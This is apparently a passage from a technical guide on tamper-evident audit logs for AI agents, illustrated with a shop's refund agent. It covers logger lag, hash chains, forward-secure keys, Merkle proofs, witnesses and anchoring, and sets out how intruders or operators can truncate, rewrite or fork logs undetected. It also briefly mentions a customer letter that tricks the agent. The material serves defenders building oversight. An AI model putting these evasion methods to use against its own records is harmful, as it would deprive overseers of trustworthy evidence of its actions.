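Mishra and Sekar measured the window in three logging systems for ordinary Linux machines: auditd, the oldest and most widely deployed, sysdig, and their own eAudit. Once a second, a script compared the current time with the time of the newest entry in the log file. Under heavy load, auditd and sysdig were between one and ten seconds behind, while eAudit had a median lag of about 75 milliseconds. On a nearly idle machine, however, eAudit's average lag was close to 10 seconds, and a few readings approached 100 seconds.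 The three fastest of 15 recent attacks on Linux needed only 8, 10 and 15 milliseconds to take over a machine and stop its logger.

eAudit's poor result on an idle machine matters for AI agents, which often work in bursts. Each processor core collected entries in its own buffer and was supposed to pass them on within 16 milliseconds. But only that core ever checked the buffer, and an idle core checks nothing, so entries could wait there for tens of seconds.

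Their new design, WinSeal, lets the cores empty each other's buffers. Whenever a core records an event, it also checks one other core's buffer, in rotation. When events are too infrequent for this, a background process wakes every 2 milliseconds and triggers a check of every buffer. A core can normally write to its own buffer without locking it, because the other cores leave a buffer alone until its oldest entry is about a millisecond old. The entries then go over an encrypted connection to a remote server, where the machine can add records but not change or remove them.

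The median window fell to less than 1 millisecond under heavy load and 3.6 milliseconds on an idle machine. About nine in ten readings were under 5 milliseconds, which is shorter than the fastest attack in the comparison, but the peak of just under 10 milliseconds was at least as long as that attack.

A short window is little help if the network fails and entries pile up on the machine, so WinSeal can also attach a message authentication code to each entry as it is created. Every entry has its own key, which the software erases after use, so an intruder who arrives later cannot find the keys for earlier entries. WinSeal chooses each key by the entry's sequence number, so the cores can compute their codes in parallel and a verifier can still check the entries that follow a lost one.

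Two earlier research systems, KennyLoggings and Quicklog2, compute the codes one at a time. In Mishra and Sekar's tests, these systems slowed programs by a factor of six to ten on one core and roughly thirty on eight cores. The systems' designers had reported overheads of around 10%, which Mishra and Sekar reproduced with much lighter workloads.

Compared with no logging, WinSeal added 9.5% to running time, or 15% with the authentication codes switched on, while eAudit added 8.4%. These are averages over four demanding server workloads, which produced up to 1.27 million events a second. Logging would probably add a smaller percentage to the running time of an agent that spends much of its time waiting for a model's reply.

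Mishra and Sekar did not measure a detection rate. They argue that detection is secure by design, and the mathematics supports this if the keys are random and disappear after use. They acknowledge that copies of a key could sometimes remain in memory, but consider the risk small. The 15% is an experimental result, while the claim about detection rests on a proof and on a careful implementation that they did not attack in their experiments.

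Another approach is to delay the action until its record is safe. Airlock holds back each new encrypted web connection until an outside ledger has the record, because nobody can undo a connection. It does not delay file operations, so an intruder who took over the recorder could still destroy the last few seconds of file records. The shop could apply the same rule to refunds by sending the payment request only after the log store confirms that it has the record. Customers would hardly notice the delay, but refunds would stop whenever the log store was down.

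WinSeal's window for tampering with an entry closes when the entry reaches the remote server. That is enough against an intruder on the agent's machine, but a shop that runs the server can still change the entry until an outsider holds a commitment to it. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculate that this leaves the shop about 17 minutes if there is one event a second and a commitment after every 1,000 events.

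### Separate accounts and write-once storage

Different people should run the log store and the agent. The recorder needs an account on the log store that can add records but cannot change or delete them, and the agent needs no account there. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* recommends letting only the agent's runtime write to the log, and using append-only or tamper-evident storage. This stops tools and plug-ins from writing to the log, but the runtime still records its own activity, so a gateway with its own account is a better recorder.

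Write-once storage prevents records from being changed or deleted once written, typically until a set retention period ends. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. That seems right if the suspect is the refund agent or the shop's database administrator, but not if the suspect administers the storage.

How much a storage administrator can do depends on the product and its settings. If the administrator can turn off the write-once rule, the rule protects the records only from other people. Even if nobody can turn it off, the administrator may be able to block new records, shorten the retention period for future records, or present a different store as the original.

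*BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI agents that design genetic material, acknowledges this weakness in its own log. One administrator controls both the log and the program that verifies it, and could cut off the end of the log or rewrite it from any point and recompute the hashes. The remedy is for a second party to keep the latest hash and the number of entries. The number matters because the first 900 entries of a 1,000-entry chain are themselves a valid chain. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), the user keeps this evidence as signed checkpoints, each containing a session identifier, a record count and a hash.

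### Finding out what is missing

A verifier cannot tell from any of this whether the recorder captured everything. Nian and colleagues define the relevant measure as the fraction of policy-relevant actions that appear in the record. Anyone can count the actions in the log, but the total number of policy-relevant actions has to come from another source.

Sequence numbers reveal a lost entry only if they are assigned before the entry can be lost. For example, the gateway could number each refund request on arrival. WinSeal numbers events in the kernel for a similar reason. Mishra and Sekar let administrators decide whether a gap in the numbers is a sign of attack, since a busy machine may also drop entries.

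If the last entry is from noon, the sequence numbers don't show whether the agent has been idle since then or the recorder has stopped. A *heartbeat* is an entry that the recorder sends at regular intervals, say every minute, with the time and the latest sequence number. If one fails to arrive, an alarm should go to someone outside the team that runs the agent. The shop should also decide beforehand what to do in that case, such as holding large refunds until the recorder is back. Heartbeats show that the recorder was running, though events may still have bypassed it.

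References between records can expose other gaps. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) requires each message between agents to cite the messages it acts on. If someone deletes the reception agent's request, the refund agent's message still cites it, so the auditor knows that something is missing. Audita then reports a wider range for each party's possible responsibility and does not clear whoever deleted the evidence. This is a sensible rule for any verifier, because treating a gap as proof that nothing happened would reward deletion. Du and Chen concede that an auditor working only from records cannot detect influence outside the recorded channel.

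### The bank's ledger

The best evidence of a missing entry often comes from a counterparty that recorded the same event for its own reasons. Suppose the shop's refunds go through its bank, and this time the shop's log has no entry for the $4,000 refund.

| Transaction | Shop's log | Bank's ledger |
|---|---|---|
| 5588 | $25 | $25 |
| 5589 | $60 | $60 |
| 5590 | No entry | $4,000 |
| 5591 | $18 | $18 |

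The shop's three entries carry consecutive sequence numbers, the hash chain verifies, and every heartbeat arrived. The accountant finds the omission only by matching the log against the bank's ledger.

The accountant should compare the log and the bank's records in both directions. A payment that appears only at the bank points to an omission from the log. An entry that appears only in the log may be a refund that failed, one that the bank has not yet posted, or one that never took place. Matching transaction numbers is safer than matching times, because a bank may post a payment a day later. The accountant also needs an itemised ledger, because a daily total would show only that $4,000 was unaccounted for.

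The bank's ledger proves that the money moved but may not show who moved it. Zhao describes a hypothetical case in which a mail gateway shows four emails from an agent's account and the agent's signed log shows three. The agent may have sent the fourth through a route that isn't logged, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. For refunds, the shop can rule out the last explanation by giving the agent its own bank credential, which no employee can use. The accountant would still need a record of approvals to find out whether anyone approved the refund.

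A model provider can serve as a counterparty too. Dai and colleagues retrieved one provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls from a set of runs, and every copy matched their ledger byte for byte. If the operator had rewritten that ledger, comparing it with the provider's copies would have revealed the change.

Automatic comparison can be accurate, but it needs tuning. On those same runs, with the rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records as fabricated. In an earlier test, the exemptions chosen beforehand had left 37 of 115 unaltered records wrongly flagged, mostly because of one harmless kind of tool output. Further exemptions reduced the 37 to one. A shop would need to work out similar exemptions for bank fees and currency conversions. It should record each exemption and who approved it, because an exemption could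 hide a real discrepancy.

Some actions involve no other party. If the agent reads a customer's file and does nothing further, no bank or mail gateway will have a record of it, so the shop can rely only on its own recorders.

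## Linking records so that an edit shows

Even if the agent cannot reach the recorder, whoever administers the file or database that stores the records can replace both a record and its hash. A hash chain makes this harder because each hash also covers the previous one, and so depends on the whole log up to that point.

### A chain of four refunds

For each new record, the recorder computes

```
h_i = H(h_(i-1) || record_i)
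```

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, h_(i-1) is the hash of the previous record, and the two bars mean that one piece of data directly follows the other. The first record has no predecessor, so the recorder uses an agreed starting value for h_0, such as a row of zeros.

Suppose the shop's log holds four refunds, and an administrator later changes the second from $4,000 to $40. The verifier starts from h_0 and recomputes each hash in turn. (The hashes below are made up and have four characters. Real SHA-256 hashes have 64.)

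| Position | Record | Stored hash | Hash the verifier computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transaction 5589, $60 | a3f1 | a3f1 |
| 2 | Transaction 5590, $40 (originally $4,000) | 7c09 | e52b |
| 3 | Transaction 5591, $18 | 1be4 | 90d7 |
| 4 | Transaction 5592, $35 | d860 | 4f3a |

The first mismatch is at record 2, the edited record. Deleting record 2 or swapping it with record 3 would also cause a mismatch, because the verifier would combine a3f1 with the wrong refund.

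The first mismatch does not always identify the edited record. If the administrator also replaces the stored hash 7c09 with e52b, record 2 passes and the first mismatch moves to record 3, which nobody has edited. An investigator should therefore treat the first mismatch as a starting point.

To remove every mismatch, the administrator has to replace the last three hashes, and the chain then ends in 4f3a instead of d860. Anyone who wrote down d860 beforehand can see that the log has changed. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proves the general version of this for the log of a gate that checks commands to robots controlled by language models. The proof requires a trusted outsider to hold the final hash. A falsifier can then change the log and still reach that hash only by finding two different inputs with the same hash, which is infeasible.

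### Rewriting the chain or cutting off its end

A bare chain uses a public calculation and no secret, so the administrator can recalculate the hashes for records 2, 3 and 4 and present a log that passes every check. An ordinary computer can do this for a million short records in seconds. The administrator can also cut off records 3 and 4 without recalculating anything, because the hashes of the first two records remain valid.

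The library that Ojewale and colleagues built to log a model's lifecycle uses this kind of chain, and its design includes no key. It stores one event per line and computes a SHA-256 hash over the event and the previous hash, starting from the fixed word "GENESIS". Its verifier recomputes the chain and reports whether it passed, how many events it checked and where the first mismatch occurred.

Suppose the log for the bank's mortgage assistant has 1,000 events. Event 400 is an approval limited to explaining products. An employee who can write to the file deletes that restriction and recomputes the hashes from event 400 onwards. The verifier reports that all 1,000 events passed. If the employee instead deletes the last 100 events, the verifier reports that all 900 events passed.

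If a log is protected only by a chain, anyone with write access can alter or truncate it undetected. Ojewale and colleagues therefore overstate what the chain can show when they write that auditors can replay it to confirm that nobody has done either. Their wider architecture provides for signatures and outside timestamps, but the library omits them because it is only a demonstration. The library would catch disk errors and careless manual edits, but not changes by a falsifier who has read its public source code.

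### Keys that move forward

Adding a message authentication code to each record stops anyone without the key from rewriting the whole log. But the recorder needs the key every time it writes, so an intruder who takes over the recorder's machine gets the key and can redo the log from record 1. A digital signature has the same weakness if the private key stays on that machine.

Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, solve this by changing the key after every record and destroying the old one. In simplified form, the recorder computes

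```
tag_i   = MAC(K_i, h_i)
K_(i+1) = H(K_i)
```

and then erases K_i. Anyone who has K_700 can compute K_701 and every later key, but cannot work backwards to K_699, because nobody can feasibly reverse the hash. The verifier has kept the starting key, K_1, somewhere safe since the log began and can compute every key from it. Cryptographers call this property *forward security* (for logs, *forward integrity*): stealing the current key does not help anyone forge earlier records.

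Suppose the shop's log eventually reaches 1,000 records, and an intruder takes full control of the recorder's machine while it is writing record 700.

| Records | Keys the intruder can get | What the intruder can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 699 | None, because the recorder has erased them | Delete records, but not alter or replace them with valid tags |
| 700 | K_700, if the recorder has not yet erased it | Forge the record |
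| 701 to 1,000 | All of them, computed from K_700 | Write anything |

If the intruder had arrived a moment later, after the recorder erased K_700, record 700 would have been protected too.

Records 690 to 699 show how the intruder got in, so the intruder wants to remove them. Editing record 695 would require K_695, which is no longer on the machine. Cutting out the ten records and moving the later ones up would also fail, because the verifier would check the record now in position 690 with K_690, which is gone too.

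The intruder's remaining option is to delete everything from record 690 onwards. That leaves 689 records with valid tags, just as if the recorder had stopped there. To detect the deletion, the verifier needs a fact from outside the log, such as a count of 695 records that the auditor noted an hour earlier.

Schneier and Kelsey make truncation harder to hide by having the recorder write a closing record when a log ends normally and then erase the last key. An intruder cannot write a closing record in position 690 without K_690, so a log that lacks one is suspicious, although a power failure can also leave a log without one.

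*Faster Yet Safer*, by Hoang, Wu and Yuan, mentions another technique, in which the auditor asks the recorder to log a known message just before an audit. In an intact log of 1,000 records, the message becomes record 1,001, with a tag made from K_1001. In the shortened log it would have to be record 690, whose tag the intruder cannot make. This test works only if the machine is still running and the auditor can reach it.

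This protection works only if the recorder erases its old keys and no copies survive. If the shop's cloud provider took a snapshot of the machine at record 300, the snapshot contains the key then in use. Anyone who obtains that key can forge every record from 300 on, so the shop needs to keep keys out of snapshots and backups.

### From shared keys to aggregate signatures

Schneier and Kelsey designed their log for machines that only occasionally contact a trusted computer, such as an electronic wallet that a bank inspects now and then. When a log begins, the machine commits its starting key to the trusted computer, so an intruder cannot later delete the whole log and pretend it never existed. The machine also encrypts each record with a key derived from that record's authentication key and its type. The trusted computer can give a reader the keys for certain types of record, which let the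 reader decrypt those records but not alter them. If the reader misstates a record's type, the key they receive will not decrypt it.

They also explain that their method is unnecessary if a fast, reliable connection to the trusted computer is always available, because the machine can then send each record there as it is written. Most AI agents that run in a data centre have such a connection. For the shop, forward-moving keys therefore matter mainly during network failures and in the short interval before a record leaves the machine.

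Bellare and Yee developed the same idea at about the same time, and their first technical report on it dates from 1997. In *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (2001), they define what it means for authentication and encryption to survive the theft of a key, and prove that their constructions meet the definitions. Their central building block is a generator that produces a stream of keys and whose current state reveals nothing useful about the earlier ones.

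Ma and Tsudik's *A New Approach to Secure Logging* describes the Bellare–Yee log, which uses one key for each time period. The log numbers the records within a period and ends the period with a special record giving their total. An intruder who breaks in during a later period therefore cannot remove a record from a finished period without detection.

A security proof applies only to the design it was written for. KennyLoggings, one of the systems that Mishra and Sekar tested, was presented as inheriting the security of Bellare and Yee's scheme, but Hoang and colleagues found a flaw that made Bellare and Yee's proof inapplicable to it. The flaw did not necessarily make KennyLoggings insecure, because a different proof could still justify the design.

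In both designs, checking the log requires the secret starting key. Jason Holt's Logcrypt (2006) replaced this shared secret with digital signatures. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on verifiable records of conversations with language models, credits Holt with combining forward security and public verification. John Kelsey wrote in a 2006 email that signatures made such logs "far more practical" (quoted in Travis H., *Interesting bit of a quote*, 2006).

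Ma and Tsudik then identified two attacks on the earlier schemes. Truncation affects all three, and what they call *delayed detection* affects the two that use shared keys. Schneier and Kelsey had reasoned that a correct tag on the last hash authenticates all the earlier records, because the last hash depends on them. This is true only if nobody has stolen the last key.

In the shop's case, the intruder who arrived at record 700 could change record 650 and recompute the hashes of records 650 to 699, but could not make new tags for those 50 records and would have to leave the old ones in place. From record 700 on, the intruder could write new records with valid hashes and tags. A verifier who checked only the chain and the final tag would find both valid. Only a check of every tag would reveal that 50 of them no longer match. Checking them all takes little computation, so a verifier has no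 good reason to skip it.

Against truncation, Ma and Tsudik replace the separate tags with a single *aggregate* tag for the whole log. In the version with shared keys, the recorder updates it for each record:

```
T_i = H(T_(i-1) || MAC(K_i, record_i))
```

The machine then erases the old aggregate, the individual MAC and the key. When the intruder arrives at record 700, the only aggregate left on the machine is T_699. To cut the log to 689 records undetected, the intruder would need T_689, which they cannot recover. A second version aggregates signatures instead of MACs, so anyone with the public key can check the log.

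The drawback is that a verifier must process the entire log to check one record. The recorder could also keep the individual tags, but then anyone could combine the first 689 into T_689 and once again truncate the log undetected. Ma and Tsudik propose an extension to prevent this.

A log with an aggregate tag also needs an outside reference. If last night's backup holds the first 650 records and T_650, the intruder can restore both and present them as the current log. The tag is still valid, so only someone who knows that the log had grown past 650 records can tell that the restored log is out of date.

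### Records written after the break-in

In all these designs, no one can rely on what a recorder wrote after an intruder took full control of it. Kelsey likewise warns in an email that such logs work only if the logging machine writes truthful entries in the first place.

The limit is more serious because the verifier usually doesn't know when the break-in happened. Schneier and Kelsey point out that an intruder could leave the real attack unlogged and write entries for a fake one several hours later. An investigator who believed those entries would trust the several hours of forged records before them. The shop therefore needs outside evidence for the time of the break-in, such as the network provider's connection records.

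Ma and Tsudik mention a partial exception, in which a trusted server or a protected hardware component periodically helps the recorder renew its keys. This can restore security once the intruder has gone, because the new keys can't be derived from the stolen one. But new keys don't make the records more truthful while the intruder still controls the recorder.

An attack on the AI agent can leave the recorder intact. If a customer's letter tricks the refund agent at record 700, but the recorder runs in a separate gateway that the agent cannot alter, records 701 to 1,000 can still be accurate. They may be the best evidence of what the agent did after reading the letter.

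### Choosing between MACs and signatures

Protecting logs with signatures allows public verification, which shared keys don't, but it requires a lot of computation (Yavuz, Ning and Reiter, 2011). Published timings roughly indicate the difference, but they come from different machines, and the signature timings are from an old laptop.

| | MAC | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Time to protect one record | 205 to 366 nanoseconds for 256 bytes, in tests by Hoang and colleagues | 5.6 to 30 milliseconds, in tests by Ma and Tsudik |
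| Time to check 10,000 records | Under 1 millisecond, at 73 nanoseconds each | 21 to 331 seconds |
| Who can check the log | Anyone who has the starting key | Anyone who has the public key |
| Who can forge the whole log | Anyone who has the starting key | Anyone who has the starting private key |

At 5.6 milliseconds per signature, one processor core could sign about 180 records a second. Current standard schemes such as Ed25519 typically take tens of microseconds, and a builder should choose one of them over the experimental schemes in those tests. They are fast enough for a shop that handles a few refunds a second, but a recorder in the operating system kernel, which may have to handle a million events a second, still needs MACs.

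The last row of the table usually matters more than speed. A customer who gets the starting key to check the MACs can also forge the log, so in a dispute each side could accuse the other of forging it. Sharing a public key doesn't create this risk.

Ma and Tsudik reduce this problem for MACs by keeping two aggregate tags with different starting keys. Ordinary verifiers get one key, and a trusted server keeps the other. A dishonest verifier can alter the log and recompute the first tag but not the second, so only the trusted server can detect the change.

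The two methods also work well together. The recorder can put a MAC on every record and sign the latest chain hash after every hundred records or every minute. Because that hash depends on all the earlier records, one signature covers them all. The signing key should also move forward, since an intruder who steals a permanent key can sign a rewritten log.

Neither method constrains an operator who keeps a copy of the starting key. If the shop keeps K_1, it can recompute all 1,000 keys and rewrite the log. The shop could give K_1 to its auditor and erase its own copy, but nobody else can confirm the erasure, and the auditor could then forge the log. With signatures, the auditor doesn't need the private key, but the shop could still have kept a copy of it. Forward-moving keys therefore protect the log against intruders, but constraining the operator requires a hash or count held outside the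 shop.

### Changing keys and record formats

A forward-moving key changes automatically, at intervals the builder chooses. Ma and Tsudik allow a change after every record, after a set number of records or after a set time, as long as the rule is fixed when the log begins. The choice determines how far back an intruder can forge records. If the key changes every hour on the hour, an intruder who breaks in at 14:50 can forge records going back to 14:00.

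Some signature schemes support only a limited number of key changes. Ma and Tsudik handle this by using the last key in each batch to sign the public key for the next batch, in a special log record. A verifier can then trace the signatures from the first key to the current one. The shop should do the same for routine key replacements, and keep the old public keys for as long as it keeps the records they verify.

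After a suspected break-in, the shop must not use the old key to approve the new one, because the intruder could use the old key to approve a key of their own. The new key needs approval from someone the intruder has not compromised, such as the shop's auditor or the authority that certified the first key. The shop should also start a new chain and keep the old one, with its last hash, as evidence.

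Record formats change too. The shop might add a currency field or start storing amounts in cents. Chepuri and Srivastava include a version number in the data that an operator signs to authorise a robot's mission, so that nobody can silently change how the gate interprets it. Each record in a log can likewise include its format version, which the hash covers, and the verifier applies the rules for that version. When the format changes, the recorder should add a record that names the old and new versions and the person who approved the change. Without that record, a verifier may mistake a routine software update for tampering.

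The shop must not convert old records to the new format in place, because every hash from the first converted record on would no longer match. Accountants who want all the records in one format can work from a converted copy.

A log that must last for decades may outlast the security of its hash function. Schneier and Kelsey suggested SHA-1 in 1998, and researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash in 2017. Someone with this ability could prepare two versions of a record, log one and later substitute the other. Before the old function becomes unsafe, the operator should hash the complete log with a stronger one and make the result the first record of a new chain. If the operator waits until forgery is practical, the new hash will protect whatever the log contains by then, including any substitutions.

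## Committing the log to outsiders

A hash chain lets the shop commit its whole log by giving the auditor one hash, but it is an inefficient way to prove anything about a single record. If the log holds a million refunds and a customer wants proof that it includes the second one, the customer has to work through the 999,998 records after it to reach the last hash.

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, also ends in a single hash, the *root*, that depends on every record. Here, though, a verifier needs very little data to check that the root covers a particular record, and does not need to see the other records.

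### One record among eight

Take a log of eight refunds, in which record 2 is the disputed $4,000. The recorder hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left:

```
                   root
              /            \
          N1-4              N5-8
         /    \            /    \
     N1-2      N3-4    N5-6      N7-8
     /  \      /  \    /  \      /  \
    L1  L2    L3  L4  L5  L6    L7  L8
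```

L2 is the hash of record 2, and N1-4 is a hash that covers records 1 to 4. The exact rules, as Laurie, Messeri and Stradling give them in *RFC 9162*, are:

```
leaf = H(0x00 || record)
node = H(0x01 || left || right)
```

The extra byte at the front marks the input as either a record or a pair of hashes, so nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a record.

Suppose the auditor already holds the root, f6d0. (Invented four-character hashes again stand in for real ones.) To prove that record 2 is in the log, the shop gives the auditor the record, its position and the hashes L1, N3-4 and N5-8. The auditor then computes the hashes up the tree.

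| Step | What the auditor hashes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Record 2, the $4,000 refund | L2 = 5b1e |
| 2 | L1 (a07c, from the shop) and L2 | N1-2 = c392 |
| 3 | N1-2 and N3-4 (18fd, from the shop) | N1-4 = 7e40 |
| 4 | N1-4 and N5-8 (b265, from the shop) | root = f6d0 |

The result matches, so the log behind that root has this exact record in position 2. The three hashes are an *inclusion proof*. If the shop had presented a $40 refund instead, step 1 and every later step would have given a different hash. The shop cannot choose other hashes that lead back to f6d0, because that would require finding two different inputs with the same hash.

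Doubling the number of records adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. A proof for one record among eight needs three hashes because 8 is 2³. A million is slightly less than 2²⁰ (1,048,576), so a proof for one record among a million needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

Crosby and Wallach tested this on a trace of 80 million system events. Their prototype needed 3 KB of data to prove that a randomly chosen event was in the log, whereas a classic hash chain might need 800 MB. It logged 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or 10,500 when other hardware did the signing.

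### Proving that the log has only grown

Merkle trees had long protected fixed collections of data published by a trusted author. Crosby and Wallach adapted them to a growing log whose author is not trusted. Their *history tree* lets the author prove that today's root commits to the same early records as last month's. Laurie and colleagues use essentially the same tree and call the proof a *consistency proof*.

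Suppose the auditor's root dates from when the log had six records, and the log now has eight. The shop sends the new root and three hashes, N1-4, N5-6 and N7-8. The auditor calculates

```
old root = H(0x01 || N1-4 || N5-6)
new root = H(0x01 || N1-4 || H(0x01 || N5-6 || N7-8))
```

If both results match, the first six records are the same in both versions, because both calculations use N1-4 and N5-6, and changing any of those records would change one of these hashes. The auditor can now discard the old root and keep the new one. If the shop had changed record 2 in the meantime, no set of hashes would have produced both roots. For a log of a million records, a consistency proof has at most 21 hashes.

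The auditor reads no refunds during this check. Crosby and Wallach argue that skipping records this way is safe because the hashes above them still fix their contents, and a later check of any skipped record would reveal a change.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log but not that it is the latest on its subject, as Valsorda points out in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*. The shop could prove that a manager approved a refund without disclosing a later record that withdrew the approval. The verifier has to read the later records to rule this out.

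Builders also need a rule for logs whose size is not a power of two. Laurie and colleagues split such a log unevenly, so that each size has exactly one tree shape. The Agent Flight Recorder of Bindschaedler and colleagues pads the tree by repeating the last record's hash, so the records A, B, C have the same root as A, B, C, C. The recorder's sequence numbers would expose the repeated record, but a new design has no reason to allow this ambiguity.

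### Certificate Transparency

The best-known use of these proofs is in web browsing. A browser confirms that it has reached a bank's real website by checking a certificate signed by a company called a certificate authority. In 2011 an intruder broke into one such authority, DigiNotar, and issued false certificates. Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers developed in response, puts certificates in public, append-only logs. The logs do not prevent a false certificate from being issued, but the website's owner can find it there.

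Each log regularly publishes a *signed tree head*, which contains the root, the number of entries and the time. *Monitors* download every new entry, check that the entries produce the signed root, and look for certificates that the website's owner never ordered. If a check fails, the monitor generally has signed proof that the log misbehaved.

The shop cannot publish its customers' refunds, so it can copy only part of this scheme. If it publishes the roots alone, outsiders can catch it rewriting its log, but only people with access to the records can notice a $4,000 refund to a stranger.

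Valsorda describes a compromise for a public directory of encryption keys, in which the log replaces each user's email address with a hash that only the directory can compute but anyone can check. Users can therefore find every entry made in their name, but nobody can extract a list of addresses from the log. He considers the design of the entry the most important part of the work, because it must let people find what concerns them without exposing anyone else. A shop could use the same method to let each customer look for refunds in their own name.

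Certificate logs also show the danger of accepting a promise to add a record instead of proof that it was added. The original logs could return a signed receipt immediately and add the certificate later, conventionally within 24 hours. In *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, Aas (2025) reports several incidents in which important logs missed the deadline. Laurie and colleagues calculate that even when a log followed the rules, someone could use a false certificate for up to twice the permitted delay before anyone could audit it. Newer logs return a receipt only after including the certificate, which Chrome requires them to do within a minute. The shop's recorder should treat a refund as committed only when it has an inclusion proof.

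Aas, whose organisation Let's Encrypt runs several of these logs, put the cloud bill for its older ones at nearly a million dollars a year. Each of those older logs kept its data in a database of 7 to 10 terabytes. The newer logs store the tree as fixed files of 256 items, which ordinary file storage can serve far more cheaply. An organisation that commits one root an hour would add only 8,760 entries a year to such a log.

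### Two versions of one log

Suppose the shop keeps two versions of its log. It shows the bank a version in which a manager approved the $4,000 refund, so that the bank doesn't suspend the shop's account, and shows its insurer a version in which nobody approved it, so that the shop can claim for theft.

| | Version for the bank | Version for the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Record 1 | The same in both | The same in both |
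| Record 2 | $4,000, approved by the duty manager | $4,000, no approval |
| Records 3 to 8 | The same refunds in both | The same refunds in both |
| Root | f6d0 | 3de7 |
| Signature and proofs | Valid | Valid |

The bank and the insurer each check their own version of the log and find nothing wrong. Checking either version more carefully would not help, because each is exactly what an honest shop would have produced if the events it records had happened.

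The equivocation comes to light as soon as the bank and the insurer compare roots. They hold two different roots for a log of eight records, both with the shop's signature, which neither of them could have forged. (They still don't know which version is true.)

If the bank's root covers six records and the insurer's covers eight, the roots will differ even if the shop is honest. The bank and the insurer then ask the shop for a consistency proof between the two roots. An honest shop can supply one as long as it still has the log, but a shop that altered record 2 cannot. Failure to supply the proof is weaker evidence than two conflicting signatures, because the shop might have lost its data.

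For this reason, Crosby and Wallach require everyone who receives a commitment to pass it on to auditors immediately, unless the logger publishes its commitments where all the auditors see the same ones. In Certificate Transparency, Laurie and colleagues concede that a log can defeat their audits by showing different clients inconsistent versions, and that clients therefore have to trust each log. They mention *gossip*, in which clients exchange the roots they have seen, but do not specify how it should work.

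### Witnesses

The bank may not know that the insurer exists, so somebody else has to make the comparison. A *witness* is an independent service that stores the latest root it has received from each log. When the shop has a new root, it sends the witness that root and a consistency proof from the old one. If the proof is valid, the witness adds its own signature, called a cosignature. According to the specification *tlog cosignature*, readers can require cosignatures from a quorum of witnesses before they trust an inclusion proof.

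A witness stores only one root per log and never reads the records, so it costs little to run. Several organisations offer the service free. Valsorda's directory uses three witnesses, which add less than a second to each update. A witness checks only that the log has grown without changes to earlier entries, so it will cosign a log even if its entries are false.

Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that a single witness can confirm that a log is append-only, while several working together can detect different versions of it. The number of witnesses needed depends on the quorum. Suppose there are three witnesses, and readers require cosignatures from two. To get two versions of its log accepted, the shop needs two cosignatures on each, or four in total, so at least one of the three witnesses would have to sign both versions. An honest witness would refuse to do that.

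One dishonest witness can still defeat this rule. The shop sends one version to the first honest witness and the other to the second, and the dishonest witness signs both. Valsorda's directory has this weakness because it requires two cosignatures out of three, and his company, Geomys, runs both the directory and one of the witnesses. He writes that a split would take a colluding quorum, but Geomys could in principle do it alone. An operator's own witness should therefore not count towards the quorum.

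If readers require q cosignatures from N witnesses, any two quorums share at least 2q − N witnesses, and a split succeeds only if all the shared witnesses are dishonest. If readers require only three out of ten, two quorums need not overlap, and both versions could pass even if all ten witnesses are honest. Valsorda's remedy is to show monitors the cosignatures of at least eight of the ten at regular intervals, so that any three witnesses include at least one of those eight.

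Public witnesses are still few and somewhat experimental. Transparency.dev counted 15 deployed devices of its main design, all of which depend on the reputation of one team at Google. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that its service has "decent odds of encountering bugs". An organization that expects to rely on cosignatures in a dispute would benefit from paying its auditor to run a witness too. The 1F916 Protocol Project's *The Agent Record* (2026), an individual proposal from a pseudonymous author, would apply witness-countersigned logs to the identity, history and memory of AI agents.

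### Four ways to anchor a root

Anchoring means storing the latest root with a party or on a medium that the operator cannot alter. The table draws on a comparison by Bindschaedler and colleagues.

| Method | What a verifier must trust | Cost | If the operator disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed digest sent to another party | The recipient, and the operator's signing key | Negligible | The recipient still has the root |
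| Transparency log | The log's operator, or enough of its witnesses | Low | The root survives if others run or copy the log |
| Timestamping authority | The authority and its signing key | Low | The root survives wherever someone kept the timestamp |
| Public blockchain | That the chain keeps running and nobody can rewrite it | Medium | The root stays on the chain |

A *signed digest* can be as simple as a nightly email to the auditor containing the root, the number of records and the shop's signature. The shop cannot take the email back once it is sent, and the auditor cannot alter it without forging the signature. This is enough for two parties who both trust the auditor, but a stranger has no reason to believe that the auditor and the shop didn't later agree to replace the root.

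A *timestamping authority* signs any hash it receives along with the current time. The shop can then show that a root existed by Monday night, so it cannot have invented that version of the log on Friday. Timestamps therefore prevent backdating, but they do not prevent equivocation, because the authority does not know what the hash represents and would timestamp both the bank's version and the insurer's version.

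Other anchors prevent equivocation only if everyone checks the same place. A shop could post its two versions to a blockchain from two different accounts. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore require each recorder to announce in advance which account and contract (a small program on the blockchain) it will use. If two roots for the same batch of records appear there, the earlier one counts, and the later one is evidence of misconduct.

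All four methods preserve only the root. The shop should therefore deposit an encrypted copy of the records with someone else in case it goes bankrupt, and arrange who may obtain the keys.

### Testing the layers one at a time

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested what each layer of protection contributes. They started with plain JSON logs and added one layer at a time: their eight-field event schema with a fixed encoding, a hash chain, Merkle trees over batches of 100 events, and anchoring on a blockchain. Each batch's root is hashed with the previous batch's root, so a missing batch would also be detectable.

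To test detection, they generated a log of 10,000 events and tampered with it at eight positions spread through the log and at the last two events. At each position they tried an edit, a deletion, a swap and a fork, which is a second version of the log that diverges from that point. They measured speed separately, over 30 runs on one Apple computer.

| Configuration | Edits caught | Deletions caught | Swaps caught | Forks caught | Median time per event | 99th percentile |
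|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20.3 µs | 0.03 ms |
| With event schema | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.0 µs | 0.01 ms |
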